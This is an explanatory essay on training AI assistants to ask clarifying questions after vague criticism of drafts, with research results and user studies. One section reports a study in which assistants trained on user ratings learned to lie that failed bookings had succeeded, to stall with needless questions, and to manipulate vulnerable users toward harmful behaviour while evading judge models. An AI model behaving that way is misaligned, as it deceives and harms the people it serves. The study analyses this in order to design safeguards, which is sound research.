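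The main score would be the quality of the outcome minus the penalties in the table. If the test had equal numbers of clear corrections and bare complaints with no clue about what is wrong, half of them about drafts and half about emails that the assistant sends at once, and users could always explain, a model that never asks would average 0.61. One that always asks would average 0.90, and one that asks only when it is about to send an email after a bare complaint would average 0.96. Because the penalties are debatable, the researchers should publish results for several sets of them, along with how often each model asks in each cell of the table. About 200 different drafts per cell would be enough to tell a model that asks 80% of the time from one that asks 90% of the time.

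The test could end with the user asking for an email that gives another client good news. If the user had objected to the cheerful greeting only because the first email was about a delay, a sober greeting here would show that the model had applied the complaint too widely.

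## Training models to ask useful questions

How often a model asks questions depends largely on what its developers reward. Researchers have tried several ways of rewarding useful questions, but nearly always for unclear first requests, so most of the results below apply to criticism only by analogy. REVOIR, described earlier, instead calculates the value of a question without extra training.

### Why preference training discourages questions

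Raters in ordinary preference training choose between two replies without seeing what happens next. Suppose the user has written "this is off", and one reply guesses at the problem by sending a new email with a different greeting, while the other asks, "Is it the greeting?" If the next draft is final, the earlier calculation put the guess at 0.5 and the question at 0.7. But the rater usually isn't the person who complained, so they can't tell that the problem was the apology, and the new email looks finished. If 70% of raters choose the email, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.85 higher than the question, by the formula given earlier, and reinforcement learning will then make the assistant guess more often.

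Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, conjecture that this is why models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. The direct evidence is fairly thin. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite earlier research in which preference training was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of how training might encourage useful questions. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a program that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and the other asked about the user's requirements. A model that judged each reply only by its immediate helpfulness favored the program. When the reward took the next two or three turns into account, the question scored much higher.

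### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to let the conversation continue before anyone chooses. They tested it on factual questions that several people had answered, and simulated a user for each distinct answer who wanted that answer. For every factual question, a model produced six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered that user.

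A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score is the share who expected that answer. If the direct answer suits one of three users and a question leads two of them to the right answer, the question is preferred because it scores 2/3 and the direct answer scores 1/3. If every user expected the direct answer, both score 1, and the direct answer is preferred because it saves the user a message.

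These comparisons then serve as preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The table shows how well the resulting models' answers matched the ones users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
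| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by their consequences clearly produced better questions than ranking them with an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. This shows that comparisons of single replies are a poor guide to which question is best. The reward model only compared questions with each other here, so the result doesn't show that raters prefer answers over questions.

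The size of the gains is a little suspicious because, with Llama 2, asking improved the score by 12.9 points on unambiguous questions, which need no clarification, and by 11.4 on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user had access to the answer and may have given hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. Someone who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints, whereas a user who complains about an email may well know more than the assistant does.

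In the last row of the table, the Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time but got only about 27% of the improvement from always asking. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. Human labels may be the wrong target, for the reasons given earlier, and the model did better than chance at answering directly when its direct answer was right (61.9% against 55.4%). Even so, this training taught models what to ask much better than when to ask.

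The method would suit bare complaints quite well. Developers could simulate several users who all respond to the same email with "this is off" but each have a different fault in mind, then reward the reply that leads the most users to an email they accept.

### Other rewards for questions

STaR-GATE rewards questions that make an ideal answer more likely. GPT-4 writes the ideal answer from a description of the user, for example a pasta recipe for a vegetarian. The model being trained doesn't get the description, so it has to ask. For each task and user, Andukuri and colleagues simulated ten conversations and trained the model on the one after which the original model assigned the highest probability to the ideal answer. After two rounds of training, a judge preferred the model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

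A model rewarded only for its questions can lose the ability to answer and keep asking questions indefinitely. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on its own final answers. They didn't try to teach it when a question is unnecessary, since every training conversation contained at least one question.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about teaching a model when to ask. Its method, ACT, starts with conversations where it is already known whether the assistant should ask or answer. It pairs a preferred reply that makes the right choice with a rejected reply that makes the wrong one, such as a good question with a premature answer. During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it answers when it should have asked, that reply becomes the rejected one. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation,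 and the reply counts as good only if the final answer is also acceptable.

ACT needs few examples. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial tables, ACT scored 82.2 at choosing between asking and answering after training on 50 conversations, compared with 69.0 for imitation of the same conversations and 59.4 for ordinary DPO. With 250 conversations, the gap almost closed, with ACT at 89.6, imitation at 86.9 and DPO at 87.7. ACT might therefore help a developer who has little data on how users criticize drafts, provided someone can label which complaints call for a question.

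CollabLLM has the broadest reward. A simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a couple of turns, and the model earns points for success at the task and for interactivity, as judged by another model. It loses points for the amount of text the user has to read and write. CollabLLM is the only one of these methods trained on revising documents, so its simulated users comment on drafts, though Wu and colleagues don't report results for vague comments separately.

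The interactivity score seems risky to reward. On document editing, training doubled it from 46 to 92 out of 100, but raised the documents' similarity to the target articles only from 32.2 to 36.8. Simply instructing the untrained model to ask questions had already raised similarity to 35.0. Training also made the model more willing to ask in general and somewhat better at choosing when. On a different test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% before training.

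### Setting the price of a question at the time of use

Most of these methods fix the trade-off between asking and guessing during training. That is awkward, because the right trade-off depends on the stakes. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that reads the price in its instructions. Its reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

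where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the price of a question and β the price of a word. The model may answer directly, give answers for several readings, or ask one question and then do either. If a question would raise expected accuracy by more than α, asking pays, which is the same rule as comparing the value of information with the cost. The invented price of 0.1 for a question about the email would be an α of 10.

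During training, the penalties varied from one conversation to the next. For each request and pair of penalties, the researchers found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all possible meanings of the request, then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging matters because a wild guess is sometimes right, so simply copying the highest-scoring conversations would teach the model to guess.

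The table shows how often the trained model, based on Gemma 2 9B, asked about a set of factual questions under three different penalties for asking. The two Gemini models were given the penalties but were not trained on them.

| Price of a question (α) | 0 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

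Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose, while Gemini 3 Flash asked only slightly fewer. The trained model responded sensibly even to penalties not used in its training.

The model was worse at choosing which questions to drop. On the financial questions, when the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, it made the right change in 62% of the cases where the best move changed, and 58% of its changes were right. On the factual questions, both figures were below 50%. So a developer could use the penalty to control how often an assistant asks, but could be less sure that it would keep the most useful questions.

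This approach is attractive for handling criticism because the same model could be given a low penalty for asking questions when it is about to send an email and a high one when it is only revising a draft. Someone still has to choose the penalties. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from users' preferences or feedback, but leave that to later research.

### CIGAsk

Li and colleagues' CIGAsk method gives separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something informative. They first trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to imitate about 1,300 conversations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made five attempts at each request and training made the better attempts more likely.

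GPT-4o played the user. It had the intended meaning of the request, but its instructions were never to give figures, to answer only the one thing the model asked, and to push back on vague questions. If the model asked for "more details", the simulated user would ask what it needed, so the model gained very little. Many real users would respond the same way, though few would do so as consistently.

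#### The reward for an informative question

Each question earns a reward that depends on the user's reply. A frozen model, which is a copy that doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct final answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed. The reward is

0.3 × (log of the probability with the reply − log of the probability without it),

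using natural logarithms. Li and colleagues limit the difference to between −0.5 and 2 so that one reply can't dominate.

Suppose the frozen model gives the right answer a probability of 10% without the reply. If the reply raises that to 60%, the reward for the question is 0.3 × 1.79 = 0.54. If a vague question raises the probability only to 11%, the reward is 0.03. If the reply makes the right answer less likely, the model receives a penalty of up to 0.15.

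This measure is a better guide than the information gain of the earlier sections, because it concerns the final answer and ignores differences in intent that wouldn't affect that answer. In the earlier example, information gain favoured the useless question "Is the greeting too cheerful?" If the frozen model assigned the same probabilities as the assistant did there, the average difference in logs would be 0.12 for that question and 0.50 for "Is it the phone call?", so CIGAsk would favour the useful one. It would still reward the useless question a little, because the reward depends on how probable the right answer becomes and not on whether the assistant's choice changes.

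#### The bonus for asking at the right time

The information reward can't help a model that never asks questions, and after the imitation phase the models never asked any. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus that depends on whether people had labelled the request as ambiguous. The last column gives my equivalents for criticism of the email.

| Request | What the model does | Bonus | Equivalent for the email |
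|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks | +0.3 | Asks what "this is off" means |
| Ambiguous | Answers | −0.3 | Changes the greeting on a guess |
| Clear | Asks | −0.3 | Queries "make the greeting more sober" |
| Clear | Answers | 0 | Makes the greeting more sober |

The asymmetry is in the last row, where the model gets nothing for correctly answering without asking. This may stop it from earning easy points on clear requests, but it also tilts the model towards asking. Let p be the probability that a request is ambiguous. Asking then earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average, and answering earns −0.3p. Based on the bonus alone, asking is better whenever p is above one third. If the last row also gave +0.3, the threshold would be one half. The threshold in practice will differ because the training method rescales rewards among attempts at the same request.

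The bonus also takes no account of the stakes, and a second or third question doesn't reduce it any further.

#### What each part contributes

The table gives the larger model's results on PACIFIC. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the final answers match the correct ones.

| Version | Score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answers at once | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
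| Original model, always asks | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Original model, decides for itself | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| After imitation only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without either | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| CIGAsk with a reference model that keeps changing | 60.7 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

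Without the bonus, the model mostly stops asking, and its questions fail about twice as often, for instance because it also writes a made-up reply or just restates the request. Without the information reward, it still asks but answers less accurately afterwards. The version with neither, rewarded only for correct answers, achieves nearly half of CIGAsk's improvement over imitation, so much of that improvement had little to do with questions.

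Freezing the reference model was important. When the model in training scored its own questions, the reward shifted as the model changed, and the result was barely better than imitation.

Each version was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. The score was also surprisingly sensitive to the strength of the bonus, which is another reason for caution. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the score by about nine points.

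The simulated user also affected how often the assistant asked questions. When a small open model played the user, its replies fitted the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases Li and colleagues checked, and the assistant trained with it asked about just 46% of ambiguous requests. Training with users who can't explain their complaints might likewise make an assistant reluctant to ask about feedback. Some reluctance would be right if real users often can't explain their complaints either.

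#### What the needless questions would mean for a user

At a rate of 26% on clear requests, someone who always writes clearly would get a needless question about one time in four. These questions would be particularly irritating after criticism, when the user has just said exactly what to change.

Only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be needless. If each question loses the user 0.1, as in the email example, the 358 questions lose 36 in total. Suppose guesses are right half the time. If a wrong answer is final, the useful questions prevent a loss of 70, and the user benefits overall. If the user can correct a wrong answer at a loss of 0.15, the useful questions prevent a loss of only about 10, and the user would be better off with an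 assistant that never asked.

The method doesn't always produce such a high rate. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, the same training produced a model that responded with questions to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with a score of 77.4. Roughly one question in six would then be needless. I expect that version would be the better assistant for most users, even though its score is two points lower.

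Adapting CIGAsk to criticism would take some work because it needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training example. A question about a table's 2019 figure has one correct answer, but an email about a late report can be written in many acceptable ways. A developer might instead check whether the new draft satisfies a written description of what the user wanted.

### Chatbots that ask what they did wrong

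Some systems ask dissatisfied users for feedback to learn from. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that made small talk and estimated from each message how satisfied the user was. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the chatbot apologized and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The developers later trained it to predict users' answers to this question, along with the messages of satisfied users.

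This is one of the few training studies in which the question follows a bad answer. People could nearly always respond to the question. In a sample of 200 replies, 53% were something the chatbot could have said word for word, and the rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. However, the users were paid, and small talk is an easy case because anyone can think of a normal reply to "What's your favourite food?"

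Users' answers to the chatbot's question made good training data. Trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation, the chatbot picked the right reply out of 20 candidates 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 of these answers raised that to 37.8%, and also adding messages from satisfied users raised it to 39.7%. When the chatbot started with 131,000 examples of human conversation, the two additions together raised its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

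The chatbot was also much better at noticing mistakes from the user's reaction than from its own uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed mistakes with false alarms, a classifier that read the reaction scored 0.84 after training on only 1,000 examples, while the best method based on uncertainty scored 0.56. An assistant facing a complaint already has the user's reaction but lacks the reason for it. This chatbot asked for a reason whenever the user seemed unhappy, without checking whether the user had already given one.

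After getting its answer, the chatbot cleared the conversation and asked for a new topic. The person who had explained the mistake never got a better reply, so by the measure used here, the question had no value of information for them. Later users and the developer benefited instead. An assistant that asks about a faulty email should at least use the answer to fix that email. The more recent studies of chat logs described earlier avoid this burden because they use feedback that users gave unprompted.

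### What ratings can teach instead

A developer might also train directly on users' ratings, hoping that useful questions will earn more approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what else such training could produce by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the equivalent of thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users.

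In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether they wanted the trip. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked for more information.

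That last tactic would look legitimate in a count of clarifying questions, even though the assistant had no use for the answer and asking only delayed the bad news. Similarly, after criticism, an assistant that can't make an apology sound sincere might keep asking what the user means by "sincere", and a test that rewards questions after vague complaints would give it credit.

In another set, users talked about personal problems, and some of them gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the assistant learned to recognize them from what they said about themselves and encouraged them, while treating everyone else properly. This is manipulation, meaning steering that bypasses a person's judgement. Averages over all users would hardly reveal it, and the trained models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of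 sycophancy and toxic language.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often an assistant would meet such people. It does show that a model trained with a fairly simple method learns to find and exploit them if they exist. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

#### When the assistant can change what the user wants

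An assistant trained on approval can earn it by improving the work or by making the user content with the work as it is. For example, a user who finds a leaving speech too formal might write "this is off". The assistant could ask, "Most people feel a formal speech shows more respect. Shall we keep it formal?" If the user agrees and gives a good rating, the assistant has earned approval without changing the speech.

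It isn't always obvious whether this is harmful. The user may have learned something about what colleagues expect, and a good human editor changes people's minds too. But a final rating rewards honest advice and pressure equally. Williams and colleagues list people's changeable preferences, along with their emotions and beliefs, among the weaknesses that training can exploit. Citing a 2024 paper led by Carroll, they doubt that any remedy proposed so far is enough without unrealistic assumptions. They also expect the problem to grow as training covers longer conversations, although their attempts with up to ten steps were too unstable to confirm this.

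### Possible safeguards

One safeguard is to score the assistant against an intent fixed before the conversation begins, so that it gains nothing by persuading the simulated user to want something else. STaR-GATE, CIGAsk and the method of Berant and colleagues all do this in some form.

But a fixed intent doesn't by itself teach the assistant to ask fair questions. Suppose the user dislikes the offer of a phone call and the assistant asks, "Is it the greeting or the apology?" A simulated user who always knows what they dislike replies that it is the phone call, so the assistant earns 0.9 and learns that leaving options out does no harm. If some simulated users were suggestible and chose the greeting, the assistant would change it and earn −0.1, because the draft would still offer the call. Training with suggestible users would therefore discourage loaded questions if the reward depended on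 the fixed intent. If it depended on the users' ratings, training could encourage them, because a user who has accepted "the greeting" may well approve of the new one.

Real users may not have a fixed intent to score against. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the data behind preference training, argues that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that wording and context influence the result. For 18.6% of prompts in the data it examined, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Those were mostly judgments about values, and someone who dislikes a greeting may have a more settled preference. But a user who can say only that an email is "off" seems likely to be still forming one.

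For such users, a developer could look for a preference that lasts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether people give the same response at another time or when the question is worded differently. Asking users the next day whether they are still happy with the email would be a better basis for reward than asking right after the assistant has persuaded them, but it would be slower, and many would not reply.

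Penalising the model for taking up the user's time is simpler, and both CollabLLM and Berant and colleagues' method do this. A penalty would have discouraged the booking assistant from stalling with requests for information, but not from lying that the booking had succeeded, because the lie was short and saved the user effort. A large penalty could even favour a leading question over a neutral one if the leading question gets a quicker "yes". Measuring the user's effort by counting words, as REVOIR also does, misses the work of figuring out why an email feels wrong.

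The most direct safeguard would be to penalize loaded questions, for example by having another model look for them, but that model might miss many of them. When Williams and colleagues had a model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. The judge models recognized open encouragement of harmful behaviour well enough but were much worse at spotting subtle steering, which is the form a loaded question would usually take. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

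Penalizing a question for its effect on users' answers may work better than penalizing it for how it is worded. A developer could put the same question to simulated users in two wordings, or with the options in a different order, and reduce the reward if their final choices differ. "Is it the greeting or the apology?" and "Is it the apology or the greeting?" should lead to the same email. This would require roughly twice as many simulated conversations, and it works only if the simulated users are about as suggestible as real people, which researchers would have to measure first.

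## How being asked affects people

The earlier calculations subtracted 0.1 for every question, as if answering always took the same effort. Studies of people answering questions show that the burden depends heavily on the question's quality. They also show that people may check the next draft less carefully after answering questions about it, and that the way a question is asked can change the answer. The calculations left out both effects. None of the studies of AI systems below looked separately at questions that follow a complaint, so this section extends their findings to criticism.

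### Effort and annoyance

The closest comparison of good questions, poor questions and none comes from web search. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues recruited 89 people online and had them gather information on topics such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington. One group used ordinary search, while the other also saw a panel above the results with a question and up to five clickable answers. The researchers wrote the questions in advance and sorted them by quality. For example, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the city in Washington among the answers, and a poor one was "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"

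In some sessions a question appeared with every search, while in others the panel appeared only when it had a question of a particular quality.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Relevant pages found | Length of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 seconds |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 seconds |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 seconds |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 seconds |
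| One with every search, including some good ones | 3.32 | 2.47 | 109 seconds |

Good questions lengthened the session, but people still found relevant pages faster. Those who saw only good questions found about 2.0 relevant pages a minute, compared with 1.7 for people who saw none and 1.4 for people who got a question with every search. Satisfaction ratings followed the same pattern, but they varied a lot from person to person, and the paper doesn't mark any of the differences in satisfaction as significant. An earlier laboratory study, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues' *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), also found that poor questions did harm, but unlike this study, it found that middling ones did too.

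A poor question may also reduce the benefit of a good one that follows. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one, and 3.33 where it followed another good one. The researchers also trained a model to predict whether a searcher would click on the next question. Its predictions were right 75.5% of the time, but only 51.7% without data on how long the person's mouse had rested on the previous question. An assistant has a similar clue when a user ignores its question and repeats the complaint, and asking again is then probably a mistake.

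People can be quite patient with questions that help. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that users in a product search experiment were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, but not many more. I doubt someone who has just written "this is off" about a four-sentence email would answer 11 questions about it.

People's responses also depend on what the question is about. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied 74.6 million instances of Microsoft's search engine Bing showing a clarifying question. Searchers often ignored the general question "What would you like to know about...?" They were much more likely to respond to "What are you trying to do?", which got up to 500% more clicks than "Which ... do you mean?" The questions appeared with different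 searches, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is consistent with reference librarians' habit of asking about purpose. If a user complains about the email, an assistant may get a better response by asking "How should the client feel after reading it?" than by asking "What do you mean?"

#### Constant questions and questions on request

People teaching a robot mostly like it to ask questions, but they also like to decide when. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of coloured paper shapes, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle on top of a square. Each person taught Simon under four conditions: Simon never asked anything, asked after every example, asked only when the examples were no longer teaching it much, or asked only when the person said, "Do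 you have any questions?"

Simon learned more accurately in all three versions with questions, and people enjoyed those versions more. Without questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught Simon the exact concept. But everyone taught the version without questions first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Participants had mixed opinions of constant questions. One found teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others disliked being bombarded or felt that they had become a minor part of the process. Participants also felt least in control when the questions were constant. When they had to choose between the two versions with occasional questions, two thirds preferred the one in which Simon waited for permission. They weren't asked to choose between constant questions and questions on request.

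A chat assistant could imitate the permission version by revising the email and adding, "I can ask a couple of questions if this still isn't right." The user then decides whether to be asked. But some of Simon's teachers forgot to invite questions, and a user who doesn't know why the email feels wrong may not realise that a question would help.

#### Questions from language models

More recent studies suggest that people will wait for an answer if the questions seem relevant. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that asks people for details about their health concerns. In interviews with 33 people, participants valued its questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. Another 130 people then used both this assistant and an ordinary Gemini model, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the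 assistant that asked questions more helpful, more efficient and better tailored to their situation.

Asking was only one of the differences between the two assistants. Google's researchers had specially trained the one that asked questions, and it showed its best answer so far in a separate column while it asked, so the user never had to choose between an answer and a question. After a complaint, an assistant could likewise show a new draft beside its question. The study measured what people thought of the answers, not whether the answers were more accurate.

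Many of the questions assistants ask aren't meant to find out anything. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify questions in four collections of conversations. In one of the four, WildChat, prompts to keep the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?", were among the most common types. After a complaint, that question would take up the user's time without revealing what is wrong.

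Borah and colleagues focused more on questions that invite reflection, such as those about the user's assumptions. These made up 17% to 28% of all questions. WildChat users wrote about 11 more words after one of them than after a comparable question of another type. The researchers treat longer replies as a sign of engagement, which is reasonable when someone wants to explore an idea, but a longer reply is extra work for someone who wants a short email fixed. In the researchers' human study, people found such questions useful mainly for advice, creative work and research.

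### Checking less after answering questions

*Is That Clear?* examined what people do with an answer after the assistant has asked them questions. Each of its 180 participants made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help. The decisions came from a set of six that included buying earbuds, renting an apartment and planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the participant hadn't yet expressed. For example, participants choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

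Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers, before they saw the assistant's recommendation. The other half saw a recommendation immediately, based on preferences the researchers' software picked at random. In both groups, the software assembled the recommendation from paragraphs the researchers had prepared.

Each participant received one recommendation that met every requirement and two that broke one requirement each. The paragraph that broke the requirement still followed the participant's chosen preference. For example, if a participant wanted to fit a lock themselves, the paragraph might recommend one they could fit but mention that a necessary bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the fault by comparing the text with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen. They then either accepted the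 recommendation or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request.

| | No questions | Questions first | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | 0.024 |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Named the fault in a faulty recommendation | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
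| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the questions had no effect. The effects were moderate. The groups differed by 0.54 standard deviations in reading time, 0.42 in evaluation time and 0.38 in the overall share of recommendations that participants accepted. Participants reported that answering the questions took little effort, rating it 2.8 out of 7.

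People who had answered questions were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for correct recommendations than for faulty ones, compared with 22 points for those who had not. But people who had answered questions accepted more of both kinds. Some of the additional acceptance was justified, because their recommendations matched preferences they had expressed. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11%.

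This complicates the comparison of faulty recommendations. A person in the group without questions might have rejected a faulty recommendation because it ignored their preferences, without noticing that it broke a requirement. Whether people named the fault is a stricter measure, and the difference between the groups on that measure could be due to chance.

#### Faults in the matter the question covered

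The evidence is stronger within the group that answered questions. Each person saw two faults, one in a part of the decision that a question had covered and one in the part that no question had.

| | Fault in a part the questions covered | Fault elsewhere | No questions at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 60% | 43% | 39% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 72% | 59% | 57% |
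| Named the fault | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| Said later that they had noticed it | 37% | 43% | 50% |

The differences between the first two columns are statistically significant in every row except the last. When the fault was elsewhere, people behaved much like those who had answered no questions. The added risk therefore lay mainly in what the assistant had asked about.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel the matter is settled, or a paragraph that follows their stated wish may look right at a glance. The experiment can't separate the two. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between groups, so they probably hadn't formed a much higher opinion of it overall.

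Suspecting a problem made little difference to whether people kept the faulty paragraph. Those who said afterwards that they had noticed the fault kept the paragraph in 24% of cases. Those who had only suspected a problem kept it in 90%, almost the same as the 92% for people who had noticed nothing.

#### What this means after a complaint

Suppose the user says the greeting was the problem, and the assistant changes it to "Dear Mr Okafor", but the client is Ms Okafor. The user sees that the cheerfulness is gone and sends the email. Participants most often missed this kind of fault, because the text does what they asked for but is wrong in another way.

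The theorem that information can't make the assistant worse off doesn't apply here, because the question also changes how carefully the user reads. Suppose that one new draft in ten contains a fresh mistake and that users accept faulty drafts at the rates in the experiment. Asking a question then raises the share of drafts with an accepted mistake from 3.9% to 5.2%. If an accepted mistake counts as a loss of 1, the extra loss is 0.013, far less than the 0.1 already subtracted for the user's effort. If it counts as a loss of 3, the extra loss is 0.039. This is seldom enough to make asking a bad idea, but an assistant that asks would need to make a quarter fewer mistakes for its users to accept the same number.

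The effect could be weaker after criticism. A user who has just found one fault has a reason to look for others, whereas the participants in *Is That Clear?* were seeing the assistant's work for the first time and had no personal stake in the locks and apartments. But a user who has complained about one sentence may read only that sentence in the next draft.

Simon's teachers made the opposite mistake. They overestimated what the silent robot had learned and underestimated the robot that asked questions, so they kept teaching the one that asked after it had learned the concept. This may be because Simon's questions kept revealing gaps in its knowledge, while the assistant's questions came before the recommendation and seemed to close the gaps. An assistant might get some of the same benefit by saying what it is still unsure of when it delivers the draft, for example, "I've made the greeting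 more formal, but I wasn't sure of the client's title."

The assistant can also recheck its own work, particularly the sentence it asked about, where the user is least likely to find a mistake. The researchers suggest this and also asking users to compare the result with their requirements. Asking users to do this adds another question, so it makes more sense before an email is sent than after every draft.

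### How a question can shape the answer

Most of the evidence that wording changes people's answers comes from people questioning other people. The classic example is Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer's *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. Estimates averaged just over 40 miles an hour for "smashed" and about 32 for "contacted".

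In a second experiment, 150 students saw one film, and a week later the researchers asked whether there had been any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had earlier been asked a question with the word "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". The wording of the earlier question seems to have altered what some of them remembered, as well as their first answer.

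A user with a draft in front of them is better protected from leading questions, because they can reread the greeting instead of relying on memory. But they have no record of their feeling that something is off, so if the assistant asks, "How much too long is the apology?", they may start to feel that it is too long.

#### Preferences that form during the question

Open questions can also change people's opinions. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other students' ratings agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters (an average correlation of 0.55), but the correlation was only 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people seize on reasons that are easy to put into words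 and then adjust their opinions to fit.

The jam study suggests a problem with asking "What feels off about it?", although the study was small and disagreeing with experts about jam isn't exactly an error. A user who can't identify the real fault may come up with a plausible one, such as length, and then sincerely want a shorter email. This is another reason to show such a user two contrasting drafts.

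People's preferences can also depend on the form in which they are asked to answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Of 173 participants, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen to play the safer one. Similarly, a user who picks the warmer of two drafts might still ask for less warmth when answering on a scale from 1 to 10. If the two answers conflict, neither is obviously the true one.

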